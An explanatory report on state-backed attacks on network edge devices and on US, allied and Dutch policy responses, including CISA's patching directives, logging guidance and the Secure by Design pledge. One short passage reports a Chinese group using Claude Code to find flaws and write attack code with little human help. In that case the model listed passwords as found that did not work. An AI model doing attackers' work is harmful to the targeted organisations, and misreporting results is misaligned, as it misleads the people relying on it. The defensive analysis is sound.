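In October 2026 two research teams linked the Cisco zero-day to China. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, described a relay network it named Silent Train. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon used the network to exploit CVE-2026-20127 and several zero-days in other companies' management products.

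Silent Train hid where the attacks came from. The group's traffic started at rented servers outside the United States and passed through a chain of hacked devices, including home routers and, later, Fortinet and Cisco equipment. In the early chains, the group used each hacked device for a single session and then restored it to its original state. Blocking the address used in one attack would have done almost nothing to stop the next, which would come from a different address.

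The researchers also explain why the group targeted systems that manage other systems. An intruder on an ordinary gateway has to search for administrators and important servers, and each step may trigger an alarm. A central controller already has access to the devices it manages, so the group could reach them without moving laterally. Segmentation offers little protection if the controller can change settings in every segment.

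Cisco Talos' *Inside KeyDrift* (2026) attributes some of the SD-WAN attacks to a group it calls UAT-11473, whose malware it names KeyDrift. IntelFusions' *Hackers planted key-stealing implant inside Cisco SD-WAN* (2026) explains that KeyDrift's main component hid inside the controller's process for handling network instructions. The attackers' commands travelled with the network's normal management traffic, and the samples contained no internet address for defenders to block. KeyDrift stole the keys that encrypt traffic between offices, so anyone who could also intercept that traffic might have been able to read it. The targets included satellite, defence and policy research organisations.

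The link to Volt Typhoon is strong but incomplete. Cisco Talos has high confidence that UAT-11473's infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train, but IntelFusions points out that Talos does not claim the two groups are the same. In February, Cisco had attributed the exploitation to a group it called UAT-8616. Several Chinese groups could share one relay network, as they seem to share exploits.

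### Replacing devices that vendors no longer support

Between these emergencies, on 5 February 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which requires agencies to remove end-of-support edge devices on a fixed timetable. MeriTalk's *CISA Orders Agencies to Rip and Replace Unsupported Edge Devices* lists the stages, and the dates below are counted from the day of issue.

| Time after the order | Date | What agencies must have done |
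|---|---|---|
| 3 months | May 2026 | Made an inventory of the devices |
| 12 months | February 2027 | Removed devices and begun to replace them |
| 18 months | August 2027 | Taken all identified end-of-support devices out of use and replaced them with supported ones |
| 24 months | February 2028 | Set up continuous discovery of edge devices, including those approaching the end of support |

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate* explains that agencies must immediately move outdated software to a supported version if the vendor offers one, unless the update would interfere with a critical function. The directive also covers network equipment that contractors manage for an agency and services they host for it.

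The order helps mainly against flaws that are already public, since the owner of a supported product can at least install a fix when one arrives. It does not stop zero-day attacks on supported products. The Palo Alto firewalls that attackers took over in October 2026 ran supported software, as did many of the SD-WAN controllers, so an agency could have replaced every old device on the first day and still been open to both attacks. The timetable also leaves some unsupported devices online for up to 18 months, although the inventory should at least show an agency which ones to watch. European law has begun to regulate the separate matter of how long a vendor must support a product.

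### Four questions decide the deadline

CISA's older patching rules either relied heavily on general severity scores or gave agencies about two weeks to fix most flaws newly listed in the KEV catalog. On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced them with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which bases the deadline on the risk to a particular system.

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on four questions: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step needed to exploit it, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. CISA publishes answers to the last three for every numbered flaw, so agencies mainly have to determine whether their systems are exposed.

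A system is exposed if untrusted or unauthenticated outsiders can reach it over a public network, according to *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, the vulnerability centre at Carnegie Mellon University. This definition includes VPN login portals, which CISA's 2023 rule on management interfaces leaves out. The guide lists all 16 combinations of answers to the decision tree's questions.

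| In KEV? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline if exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
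| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the administration page of a firewall. An attacker could automate the whole attack and gain total control of the firewall, but no one is known to have exploited the flaw, so it is not in KEV. An agency has three days to install the fix if its administration page is open to the internet, and 60 days if the page can be reached only from an isolated management network.

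Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that deadlines change with the facts, and that taking a system off the internet can change them. If the first agency takes its administration page off the internet on the second day, it also gets 60 days. It can then test the update and restart the firewall at a convenient time. Taking the page off the internet also protects the agency against the next flaw in it.

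If attackers start using the flaw and CISA adds it to KEV, both agencies have three days and must look for signs of an intrusion. An agency no longer gets extra time for closing the page. The October attack on Palo Alto equipment supports treating both agencies the same, because the intruders there also took over a management server that was not on the internet.

Exposure changes the deadline in six of the eight pairs, so agencies have a reason to take systems off the internet. The incentive is weaker for VPN portals and access proxies because outsiders have to reach them. A serious flaw in an access proxy would therefore carry the short deadline.

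### Three days to patch and look for an intruder

Forensic triage is a quick check of whether an attacker got in before the patch. In CISA's guidance, as Inside Privacy summarises it, the deadlines run from when CISA adds the flaw to KEV. Within two hours, an agency should identify the affected systems and set up a way to communicate that does not depend on them. It should then save memory contents and other evidence that a restart would erase, and install the patch within the first day.

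The agency should begin containment between 6 and 24 hours after the listing, without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder too early. Analysts spend the second day looking for stolen access, movement to other systems and signs that someone copied data. By the end of the third day, the agency should have a report with a timeline and recommended next steps.

This sequence addresses a weakness in ordinary patching that the Ivanti and Cisco attacks had exposed. An administrator who updates and restarts a gateway may close the flaw but erase evidence of the intrusion and leave stolen passwords valid. However, triage can only find what the device has recorded, and many edge devices record little. Three days may not be enough to find any trace of attackers like those behind KeyDrift, who delete logs and hide inside a legitimate process.

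### AI and the race between patch and attack

CISA (2026) gives AI as one reason for the shorter deadlines, saying it "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" between a patch and its exploitation. This concern is about known flaws and rests on a technique that attackers used long before AI.

An attacker can use a vendor's patch to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose an update adds a length check to the program that reads login requests. An attacker can unpack and compare the old and new versions to find the function that changed, then work out which input the old version mishandled and build an exploit to use against customers who have not updated. This takes a skilled person hours to weeks. An AI model that can read the code, suggest inputs and test them repeatedly could speed up much of this work and let less skilled attackers do it.

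WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape*, written for US water utilities, says AI increasingly lets attackers find and exploit flaws faster than ever before. It points to Anthropic's then-new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In *How CISA’s BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, DePinto and Wang claim that attackers can now exploit flaws in hours or minutes rather than the weeks or months it once took. They offer no measurements, and their employer, Datadog, sells software for ranking flaws.

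The evidence that attackers use AI is stronger than the evidence that it has already made exploits appear sooner. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. The model searched for flaws and wrote attack code with little human help. The attacks succeeded in only a few cases, and some of the passwords the model listed as found did not work. The PHP2Shell attackers used AI models too, but that alone doesn't show how much time the models saved them.

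AI could also lead vendors and researchers to report more flaws than agencies can fix at once. In the directive, CISA therefore lets agencies leave low-risk flaws until the next major upgrade, so that staff can work on the dangerous ones.

These measures don't shorten the life of a zero-day that a state keeps secret, because a three-day deadline has no effect until someone discovers the attack. If AI helps a state find new flaws in gateways, the state can build up its stock of zero-days faster. Vendors can use the same AI models to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers find them, but customers then have more updates to install.

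### Flaws without a patch

The most important objection to BOD 26-04 is that the guidance covers neither flaws without a patch nor attacks that begin before a flaw enters the KEV catalog. The law firm Wiley Rein raised it on the day CISA issued the directive, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), which also calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". CISA normally expects agencies to install the specific patch, and tells those that would have severe difficulty doing so to contact it.

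Events in October 2026 supported the objection. CISA's deadline for fixing the Linux flaw Fragnesia passed more than three weeks before Palo Alto announced its fixes, so an agency with Palo Alto firewalls could not have met it by patching. The agency could close the management page, and disconnect the firewall if it found an intruder, but the deadline table gives no deadline for either step when no patch is available.

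CISA has so far handled such cases through emergency directives. In the Ivanti case it first ordered a mitigation and then disconnection. An order written for one product can take account of what the vendor has released and what the attackers are doing, but CISA has to write it while the attack is under way. A standing rule could help, for example by requiring agencies to disconnect an exposed device after three days if it has a flaw in KEV and no patch or effective mitigation exists. Disconnecting a VPN gateway would cut off remote staff, so agencies would need a second way to connect that does not use the same product.

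### How far agencies have complied

Little information about compliance is public. Emergency Directive 24-01 required CISA to report on the agencies' progress to senior officials by June 2024, but did not require it to publish the report. In November 2025, CISA disclosed that agencies had reported some Cisco ASA firewalls as patched although they were running a version that was still vulnerable. CISA noticed the error only because it checked the version numbers.

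CISA also has limited means of enforcing its deadlines. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the KEV rule of 2021 made agencies report their progress but did not penalise those that missed a deadline. Under BOD 26-04, agencies must keep letting CISA scan their systems and must confirm their list of internet addresses every quarter. CISA can check some claims about exposure this way, but it cannot tell from an outside scan whether an agency has patched a server on its internal network or triaged carefully.

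It is too early to judge the two directives of 2026 by their results. Under BOD 26-02, only the inventory was due before the end of the year. BOD 26-04 gave agencies until 7 December 2026 to adopt its deadlines, and FedRAMP (2026) applied the same date to matching rules for cloud providers. A useful test would be whether agencies fix or take offline a larger share of exposed devices within three days than they did under the old rules.

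Private companies don't have to follow any of these orders unless a government contract requires it. AFCEA quotes a CISA official, Butera, as saying that CISA has authority only over civilian agencies of the federal executive branch, though it encourages everyone else to adopt the same practices. A company can easily copy the deadline table, but it has to decide for itself when to disconnect a gateway its staff depend on.

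## Allied guidance and the intrusion at the Dutch defence ministry

CISA's orders bind only US civilian agencies, so most other organisations must rely on advice. In February 2025 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published four documents on securing edge devices. Agencies from the Czech Republic, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea also contributed. The Dutch contributors were the civilian and military intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD. A year earlier, they had reported Chinese malware on a firewall at the Dutch defence ministry.

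### The four documents

CISA listed the lead agency for each document when it announced them.

| Document | Lead agency | Readers | What the agencies ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Considerations for Edge Devices* | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Administrators and manufacturers | Learn from past attacks, protect existing devices and build safer ones |
| *Digital Forensics Monitoring Specifications for Products of Network Devices and Applications* | Britain's NCSC | Manufacturers, and customers choosing a product | Meet a minimum standard for logs and for collecting evidence |
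| *Mitigation Strategies for Edge Devices: Executive Guidance* | Australian Signals Directorate | Executives of large organisations and critical infrastructure | Make edge devices a priority |
| *Mitigation Strategies for Edge Devices: Practitioner Guidance* | Australian Signals Directorate | Network, security and procurement staff | Carry out seven strategies in detail |

The executive guide mostly summarises the seven strategies and links to older national advice. In it, the agencies write that edge devices "have a poor track record for product security". The practitioner guide contains most of the detail.

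### Which measures work against an unknown flaw

The Australian Signals Directorate does not rank its seven strategies, but they differ greatly in how much they help against a zero-day.

Two of the recommended measures, turning off unused features and ports and taking management interfaces off the internet, keep an attacker's traffic away from the faulty code. Many firewalls offer a VPN service by default, so a company that bought one only to filter traffic may be exposed to VPN flaws without knowing it. The directorate gives similar advice about programming interfaces and IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, on networks that use only the older one.

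The directorate argues, without giving figures, that critical flaws appear more often in management interfaces than in services built to face the internet. The long record of SSL VPN flaws suggests that those services are not much safer.

An inventory helps an organisation find forgotten services and turn them off, though it doesn't block attacks by itself. In its work with organisations, the directorate has often found edge devices that were missing from the owner's asset management system. Over two months, its researchers found 17.9 million devices in Australia that were visible from the internet and identified 212,000 of them as edge devices, though the count doesn't show how many were vulnerable.

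Careful buying can reduce the number of unknown flaws. The directorate suggests that buyers check how quickly a vendor fixed past flaws and how openly it disclosed them, and that they prefer vendors that use memory-safe programming languages. These languages prevent mistakes such as copying a long login field into a space too small for it, but not faulty permission checks like the one in Ivanti's gateways.

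Patching can't stop a true zero-day, but installing every update is still worthwhile. According to the directorate, vendors don't always announce that an update fixes a security flaw, especially when their own staff found it. A customer who installs only the advertised security fixes may remain vulnerable to a flaw that the vendor has already corrected.

Strong logins don't stop an attacker who gets in without logging in, but the directorate's advice to keep edge devices separate from a company's main Active Directory helps after a break-in. The directorate has seen Volt Typhoon and another Chinese group, APT40, exploit the link between edge devices and Active Directory, including an account that an edge device used to look up employees. The intruders in both Palo Alto attacks of 2026 used an account of this kind. A company that needs such an account can set an alert for any use of it to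 contact a computer other than the one it is meant to query.

None of the seven strategies keeps out an attacker who has a pre-authentication zero-day in a VPN portal that staff need. In that case, an organisation can at best detect the intruder and limit how far they get.

### Logs that an intruder cannot erase

The directorate advises organisations to send log events from each edge device to a central system as they happen. A separate firewall should allow only the log traffic through, and the edge device should be unable to change or delete logs it has already sent.

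An intruder on the gateway can still stop it from sending anything further, but an analyst may then notice that a busy device has stopped sending. The directorate also lists events that deserve immediate attention, including unexpected reboots, new tunnels and large transfers to the internet.

The British-led document is aimed at manufacturers because a device can only send what it records. Britain's NCSC wants devices to record important events by default, such as logins and configuration changes, and to be able to send those records elsewhere almost immediately. It also wants owners to be able to copy a device's memory and permanent storage for investigators.

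Such a standard would have helped customers of several vendors earlier. Ivanti's customers could not read their system logs without the company's help, and in 2025 CISA had to give agencies special instructions for collecting memory from Cisco firewalls. Even if a device met the standard, its logs and the copies of its data could be false, because an intruder with full control can change the software that produces them.

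Logging also adds code that an attacker can target. *Het logboek ontbrak, van het OM tot de NetScaler* (Lahousse, 2026) describes a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a gateway and load balancer. The device wrote unfiltered text from outsiders, such as the user name in a failed login, to a log file. Another program later processed that file with full privileges, so an attacker could take over the device by submitting a crafted user name in a failed login. The directorate had asked for checks on such input in the systems that collect and read logs.

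Analysts also have to change what they look for in the logs. Britain's NCSC warned that fixed lists of malicious internet addresses are becoming less effective against groups that hide behind hacked devices. Unusual behaviour by the organisation's own gateway stays useful as a clue for longer than the address an attack came from.

Good logs can also help other organisations. The directorate asks victims to report suspicious activity partly because these reports can lead to the discovery of a zero-day.

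### Advice without deadlines

The guidance is voluntary. CISA only "urges" manufacturers and operators of critical infrastructure to follow it, and the Australian Signals Directorate says its guides are for information. Unlike Norway's advice on SSL VPNs, the guidance sets no dates, and nobody has to report progress.

No public figures show how many organisations have adopted the seven strategies or how many manufacturers meet the logging standard. The indirect evidence comes mostly from the Netherlands and is discouraging. According to *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), the yearly assessment by the Dutch national coordinator for security (NCTV), the digital resilience of Dutch organisations is growing more slowly than the threat. This judgement covers cyber security in general and does not measure edge devices.

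Outsiders could measure at least part of the uptake. Repeated internet scans would show whether organisations have closed management interfaces since February 2025, and a laboratory could buy new appliances and check what they log by default.

### How COATHANGER survived restarts and upgrades

In February 2024 the MIVD and AIVD published a technical report on the malware found on the defence ministry's firewall. They named the malware COATHANGER after a phrase in its code. According to The Jerusalem Post's *China cyberspies hacked computers at Dutch defense ministry*, this was the first time the Netherlands had publicly attributed cyber espionage to China. Paubox's *Dutch intelligence warns of extensive Chinese hacking campaign* quotes the services as having "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

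The firewall was a Fortinet FortiGate. The attackers got in through CVE-2022-42475, a memory flaw in its SSL VPN that let them run code without logging in. They then installed the COATHANGER malware to keep their access. It regularly connected to a server they controlled, which let them run commands on the firewall.

Restarting a device normally removes a program running only in its memory. COATHANGER survived because it injected a backup copy of itself into the process that restarts the system. When an administrator restarted the firewall, the same process brought the malware back.

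COATHANGER also survived firmware upgrades, so installing Fortinet's fix after the break-in did not remove the attackers. An upgrade replaces the vendor's software, but on an infected firewall the attackers' code is already running when the upgrade begins and has a chance to preserve itself.

Administrators inspecting the firewall with its built-in tools would have seen nothing unusual, because the COATHANGER malware intercepted programs' requests to the operating system for information about files and left its own files out of the results. The only way the services knew to remove it was to format the firewall, reinstall its software and configure it again.

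The services advised organisations that found an infection to isolate the firewall immediately and make a full copy of its contents for investigators. The British-led logging standard would make these steps easier.

### What segmentation limited at the ministry

The infected firewall served a research network with fewer than 50 users. They worked on unclassified research and development projects and collaborated with two research institutes outside the ministry. The attackers explored this network and copied a list of user accounts from its Active Directory server.

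The ministry had separated the research network from its other networks before the attack, and the services credited this with limiting the damage. The attackers controlled the firewall and could reach the research systems, but this gave them no route to the rest of the ministry. In the PHP2Shell attack of 2026, by contrast, intruders used one firewall to reach the server that managed all the victim's firewalls.

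This is good evidence for segmentation because a capable state group had full control of an edge device, but it is only one case. The services have not described any attempt to cross into another network, so it isn't clear how hard the attackers tested the barrier, and they may have been caught before they tried.

The ministry also benefited because the researchers had not stored classified designs on the research network, where segmentation could not have protected them. The stolen account list could have caused further harm if employees had used the same usernames and passwords on other systems.

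A second Dutch case supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In 2025 Chinese hackers got into routers at small Dutch internet and hosting providers. The Record's *China cyber capabilities match US, Dutch intel says* reports that the defence ministry did not believe they had moved from the routers into the providers' internal networks. Those networks may have been well separated from the routers, but an internet provider's router carries other people's traffic, so the hackers might not have needed to go further.

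### More than 20,000 firewalls

The MIVD kept investigating after the February report and found that the breach of the ministry's firewall was part of a much larger campaign. The Dutch NCSC's *Ongoing state-sponsored cyber espionage campaign via vulnerable edge devices* reports that the attackers gained access to at least 20,000 FortiGate devices worldwide within a few months in 2022 and 2023. They knew of the flaw at least two months before Fortinet disclosed it in December 2022, and they broke into 14,000 devices in that time.

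About 70% of the known victims were therefore hacked before the flaw was disclosed. Patching immediately on disclosure could have protected at most the other 6,000 or so. Taking the management interface off the internet would not have helped, because the flaw was in the VPN service. Organisations that had the SSL VPN switched on but did not use it could have avoided the attack by turning it off.

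The attackers first broke into as many firewalls as they could, and later installed malware on those whose owners interested them. The targets included dozens of Western governments and diplomatic institutions, and many defence companies.

This makes it hard to say whether the Dutch ministry was the victim of a zero-day attack. The intrusion dates from 2023, after Fortinet had disclosed the flaw. The attackers may have exploited it in an unpatched firewall, or returned to a firewall they had already entered in 2022.

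In its account of the campaign, the Dutch NCSC writes that the attackers had access to at least 20,000 firewalls, but that nobody knows how many of them received the COATHANGER malware. Its shorter factsheet on edge devices is less careful, stating that COATHANGER itself compromised more than 20,000 devices. The Dutch services thought it likely that the attackers could extend their access at hundreds of victims worldwide, for example to steal data. They also thought it possible that the attackers still had access to many victims' systems in mid-2024, because COATHANGER is hard to find even with the technical report.

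The NCSC concluded that organisations can hardly prevent the first break-in when the attacker has a zero-day. It advised them to "assume breach", which means planning as if an intruder were already inside or about to get in. In practice, organisations do this by dividing the network, monitoring it and preparing to investigate intrusions.

### The prosecution service that had no logs

In the summer of 2025, a few months after the Five Eyes guidance came out, attackers exploited a zero-day in the Citrix NetScaler devices of another Dutch government body, the public prosecution service. Lahousse summarises the findings of an independent commission, published on 8 October 2026.

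The attackers installed a backdoor by 19 June 2025, six days before Citrix disclosed the flaw. On 20 June they were able to log in to the mail server with an employee's account. The prosecution service learned of this when the NCSC warned it on 16 July. It disconnected from the internet the next day, after the attackers had had access for about four weeks.

The service was not monitoring the NetScaler devices. It had used a justice ministry monitoring licence until the licence ended in November 2023, and nobody had arranged a replacement. Money for a new system came only in the autumn of 2024. By the time of the attack, staff had installed the new software but had not connected the logs to it.

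The commission thought the facts were consistent with an intrusion started by a state-linked party, but the office network had kept too few logs for it to establish exactly what had happened. The prosecution service says that its high-security environment was not compromised and that it has no reason to believe anyone stole information. The second statement is weak reassurance because there are so few logs.

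Better logging might have revealed the attackers before 16 July, though it would not have kept them out on 19 June. The service could also have identified much more precisely which systems they had touched, instead of having to cut off the whole organisation.

### The Dutch advisory of October 2026

On 7 October 2026, the day before the commission's report appeared, the AIVD and MIVD published new advice on edge devices with the NCSC. They expect a strong increase in Chinese attacks through these devices in the coming years, according to the AIVD's *Cyber Advisory Edge devices systematically targeted by Chinese cyber threat actors* (2026). The MIVD had already forecast more such campaigns in its annual report that April.

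The services base the forecast on how well Chinese hackers know the products. *Veiligheidsdiensten AIVD en MIVD verwachten meer Chinese cyberaanvallen*, a Blik op nieuws article carrying the defence ministry's statement, reports that the hackers study Western hardware and software in great detail and sometimes have the secret source code. They can then search for flaws without the manufacturer knowing.

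Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions without its source code. A researcher can buy a firewall, extract its software and translate the machine instructions into something a person can follow. This is slow, because the names and comments that the programmers wrote are gone. Someone with the source code can skip this work and search directly for, say, every place where the program copies a field from a login request. Cybernews' *Dutch intelligence agencies sound alarm over growing Chinese threat to edge devices* confuses reverse engineering with reading source code when it says that the hackers reverse engineer the source code.

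The services add that AI helps the hackers find and exploit flaws faster. They have not published the intelligence behind any of these claims, so outsiders can't check them. The claim about source code is plausible, since state-backed hackers stole source code from F5 in 2025. China's embassy in The Hague rejected the advisory as "rife with false information and groundless accusations", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China firmly opposes Dutch security report's groundless accusations*).

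Much of the advice repeats the guidance of 2025. The services want organisations to install updates as soon as possible, because Chinese hackers also use known flaws. They also want a second login factor required throughout the organisation. They recommend firewalls with rules written for the particular network, intrusion detection systems, segmentation, and encryption of data at several layers. Encryption helps if the intruder can't reach the keys, but not much against someone who has logged in as an employee, because the application will decrypt the data for him.

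The services are more specific about logging than the Five Eyes agencies had been. They recommend storing logs in a central system in a shielded part of the network and keeping them for at least six months, preferably a year or more. The practitioner guide of 2025 gives no minimum period. The services explain that victims often can't provide the logs investigators need, because they never kept any, deleted them too soon, or stored them only on the hacked device. Their experience comes from organisations that asked for help or came under investigation, so other organisations may do better.

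Six months of records would have covered the whole attack on the prosecution service. That would be too short for an intrusion like the one through Cisco's SD-WAN controllers, where attackers used a zero-day for about three years before anyone noticed. An inconclusive investigation is much worse than the expense of extra storage, so a large organisation has good reason to choose the longer period.

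The services also ask organisations to train staff in digital investigations and let them practise regularly, which should make it less likely that someone restarts a device before saving the evidence.

### Using equipment from different vendors

The Dutch services' most distinctive recommendation is to combine edge devices from different vendors across the layers of a network's defence, so that an attacker who knows one product line can't use that knowledge to break through several layers. The Australian Signals Directorate had made a related suggestion in 2025, to consider alternative suppliers as a precaution against unforeseen flaws and supply problems.

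Suppose a state has a working zero-day for one gateway product in ten. If a company puts two firewalls of the same brand one behind the other, the state has a 10% chance of getting through both. With two different brands, it needs a separate flaw for each, and the chance falls to 1% if the flaws are independent.

Mixing vendors helps when an attacker must get through one device after the other, but it makes matters worse when both devices face the internet and he can choose between them. For example, a company might use one brand of VPN gateway at its headquarters and another at a branch, with both leading to the same internal network. The attacker then needs a flaw in only one of them, and the chance that he has at least one rises from 10% to 19%.

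The assumption that flaws are independent is also too optimistic, because different brands often contain the same open-source components. A flaw like PHP2Shell can therefore affect firewalls from two vendors.

Using a second brand also means that administrators have to learn two products, follow two sets of security notices and install two sets of updates, and a small team may configure both products badly. Companies that keep a spare firewall in case the main one fails usually need two of the same model, because the devices have to share their settings and connections. In the captive portal attack of April 2026, the attackers forced the main firewall to hand over to the spare, then broke into the spare too.

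For most organisations, the best place for a second brand is probably between the VPN gateway and the few systems that matter most. The organisation then has one extra product to maintain, and an attacker who has taken over the gateway needs a different flaw to reach those systems.

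## The Secure by Design pledge and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Customers cannot inspect or correct the code in the firewalls they buy, and governments have tried two ways of getting the makers to do it. In May 2024 CISA launched the Secure by Design pledge, a set of voluntary goals for software companies. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is a law that sets security requirements for most products containing software sold in the EU and imposes fines for violations.

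### Seven goals without enforcement

Companies that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise to work in good faith towards seven goals over the following year. One goal concerns CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of software flaws.

| Goal | What the company works towards | Effect on a pre-authentication zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | More customers using a second login factor | None |
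| Default passwords | Fewer passwords shared by every copy of a product | None |
| Classes of vulnerability | Far fewer flaws of one or more kinds | Can prevent the flaw |
| Security patches | More customers installing updates | Helps once a fix exists |
| Disclosure policy | Letting outsiders test products and report flaws without legal threats | May lead to earlier discovery |
| CVE records | Prompt and accurate entries for serious flaws | Helps customers respond after disclosure |
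| Evidence of intrusions | Better means for customers to gather evidence | Can reveal the attack |

A class of vulnerability is a group of flaws that come from the same kind of mistake. In SQL injection, for example, a program lets text from an outsider become part of a database command. A company can prevent nearly all such flaws by requiring its programmers to send outside text to the database separately from the command, so the database never runs it. This also removes flaws nobody has found yet, which is why the goal matters so much for zero-days.

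Second login factors and unique passwords help against attackers who guess or steal passwords, but only if the product sets them up properly. *Secure by Design in practice* (McKerchar, 2026) reports that some accounts on Sophos firewalls had no second factor because nobody had ever logged in to them. An attacker who guessed the password of such an account could log in first and register his own device as the second factor. Sophos now emails the registration code to the account's owner.

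The pledge is "not legally binding", and CISA neither enforces nor verifies it. A company picks the classes of flaw it will work on and may begin with only some of its products. It should publish an account of any measurable progress within a year, and if it makes none, CISA encourages it to explain what it tried. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told reporters that the approach's strength was transparency, because customers would see which vendors took security seriously (ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program*). Transparency works only if companies report in enough detail for customers to compare them.

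### Signatories and progress reports

CISA announced 68 signatories at the pledge's launch, including Cisco, Fortinet, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. The pledge had more than 230 by autumn 2024, according to CyberScoop (2024), and CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* later listed 267, among them Barracuda, Check Point, Citrix and F5. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* gives 367, exactly 100 more, which could be a later count or a misprint. The signatories include most of the companies whose gateways and firewalls state hackers have broken into.

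Far fewer companies have reported on their progress than have signed the pledge. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* lists ten, including Fortinet and Citrix but not Ivanti or Palo Alto Networks. The list is incomplete, since it also omits Sophos, which has published detailed reviews. In the first of these, McKerchar (2025) admitted that Sophos had not fully met every goal.

The programme lost much of its leadership at CISA in 2025. Easterly left in January, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two of the senior advisers behind Secure by Design, resigned in April. CISA lost about a third of its staff that year. In January 2026 the White House budget office ended a government-wide rule requiring agencies to obtain a statement from software suppliers about how securely they develop their products. Each agency can now decide whether to ask for one. Companies can still sign the pledge, but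 the US government has given up one of its few ways to put pressure on those that ignore it.

### What three signatories did, and what attackers exploited

Fortinet has reported on all seven goals. Windsor (2025), the company's security chief, writes in *CISA's 'Secure by Design' Pledge* that 95% of its cloud customers use a second login factor and that none of its products still has a default password. He is much vaguer about classes of flaw. He writes, without giving numbers, that Fortinet "has begun removing" SQL injection and buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a space than it can hold.

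Attackers have exploited both kinds of flaw in Fortinet products since the company signed. In May 2025 Fortinet disclosed CVE-2025-32756, a buffer overflow that attackers had already exploited in its FortiVoice telephone systems. Two months later, attackers began exploiting CVE-2025-25257, an SQL injection flaw in FortiWeb, a firewall that protects web applications. CVE-2024-55591, a zero-day in FortiOS, was a different kind of flaw that let attackers bypass the management interface's login and gain administrator access.

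After the January 2024 attacks on Ivanti's VPN gateway, the company's chief executive promised to overhaul its security (ITPro's *Ivanti chief exec promises revamped security approach after Connect Secure fiasco*). Ivanti describes itself as the first company to sign the Secure by Design pledge. The January attacks exploited two zero-days, a faulty permission check and a command injection. Attackers later exploited two buffer overflows in the same gateway.

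One was CVE-2025-0282, which attackers were already using when Ivanti disclosed it in January 2025. Researchers at watchTowr found that the program copied a field from the client's message into a 256-byte space. The programmers had used a copying function with a length limit, but set the limit to the length of the incoming text instead of the size of the space.

The other, CVE-2025-22457, was a flaw in how the software handled a field that could contain only digits and full stops. Ivanti fixed it in February 2025 as an ordinary bug, because its engineers thought an attacker limited to those characters could not take over a gateway. By mid-March a suspected Chinese group was exploiting it, probably after studying the fix. Ivanti did not publish the CVE until April, so customers who had skipped the February update had no earlier warning that it fixed a serious vulnerability. The pledge's goal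 on CVE records should reduce this kind of problem.

Ivanti has since released version 25.X of the gateway, which runs on a newer Linux system with stricter limits on what each program may do. In Security MEA's *Ivanti Debuts New Ivanti Connect Secure Version 25.X*, an Ivanti executive calls the release "tangible evidence of our commitment". The change is substantial, but it came more than a year after Ivanti signed the pledge and did not help customers on older versions.

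Palo Alto Networks has had several kinds of flaws since signing the pledge. The captive portal zero-day of spring 2026 was a buffer overflow. On 13 May the company published CVE-2026-0257, a flaw in its VPN service that let an attacker connect without a valid login. Under certain settings, the service accepted cookies without properly checking that they were genuine (Intruder, *CVE-2026-0257*, 2026). CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog 16 days later. In October the company patched another zero-day (Kovacs, *Palo Alto Networks Patches PAN-OS Zero-Day Exploited for Remote Code Execution*, 2026). According to WindowsForum's *CVE-2026-0322 PAN-OS Root RCE Under Active Exploitation* (2026), it gave full control of the firewall to someone already logged in to its management interface. PHP2Shell, which followed within two weeks, was in code that Palo Alto had not written.

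Buyers who chose a gateway from any of the three companies because its maker had signed the pledge would still have been exposed to zero-days. But these cases don't prove that the pledge achieved nothing. The companies promised effort within a year, some of the faulty code was much older than the pledge, and there is no comparable group of makers that didn't sign.

### Why a maker may publish more flaws

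The number of flaws a maker publishes depends on how many its products contain, how many of those someone finds, and how many the maker then discloses. Suppose firewall A contains 100 unknown flaws, and its maker finds, fixes and publishes 5 in a year. Firewall B contains 40, and its maker finds, fixes and publishes 20. Firewall B has four times as many published flaws, but only 20 left for attackers to find, compared with 95 in firewall A.

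CISA therefore warns in the pledge that a company's count may rise for a while when it starts removing a class of flaw. The count can also rise because programmers are writing worse code, and buyers can't tell which is the cause from the total alone. They learn more from who found each flaw first. Twenty flaws that a maker found in its own laboratory are a better sign than three that investigators found on hacked firewalls. It is also a bad sign if flaws keep appearing in a class that the company says it is removing.

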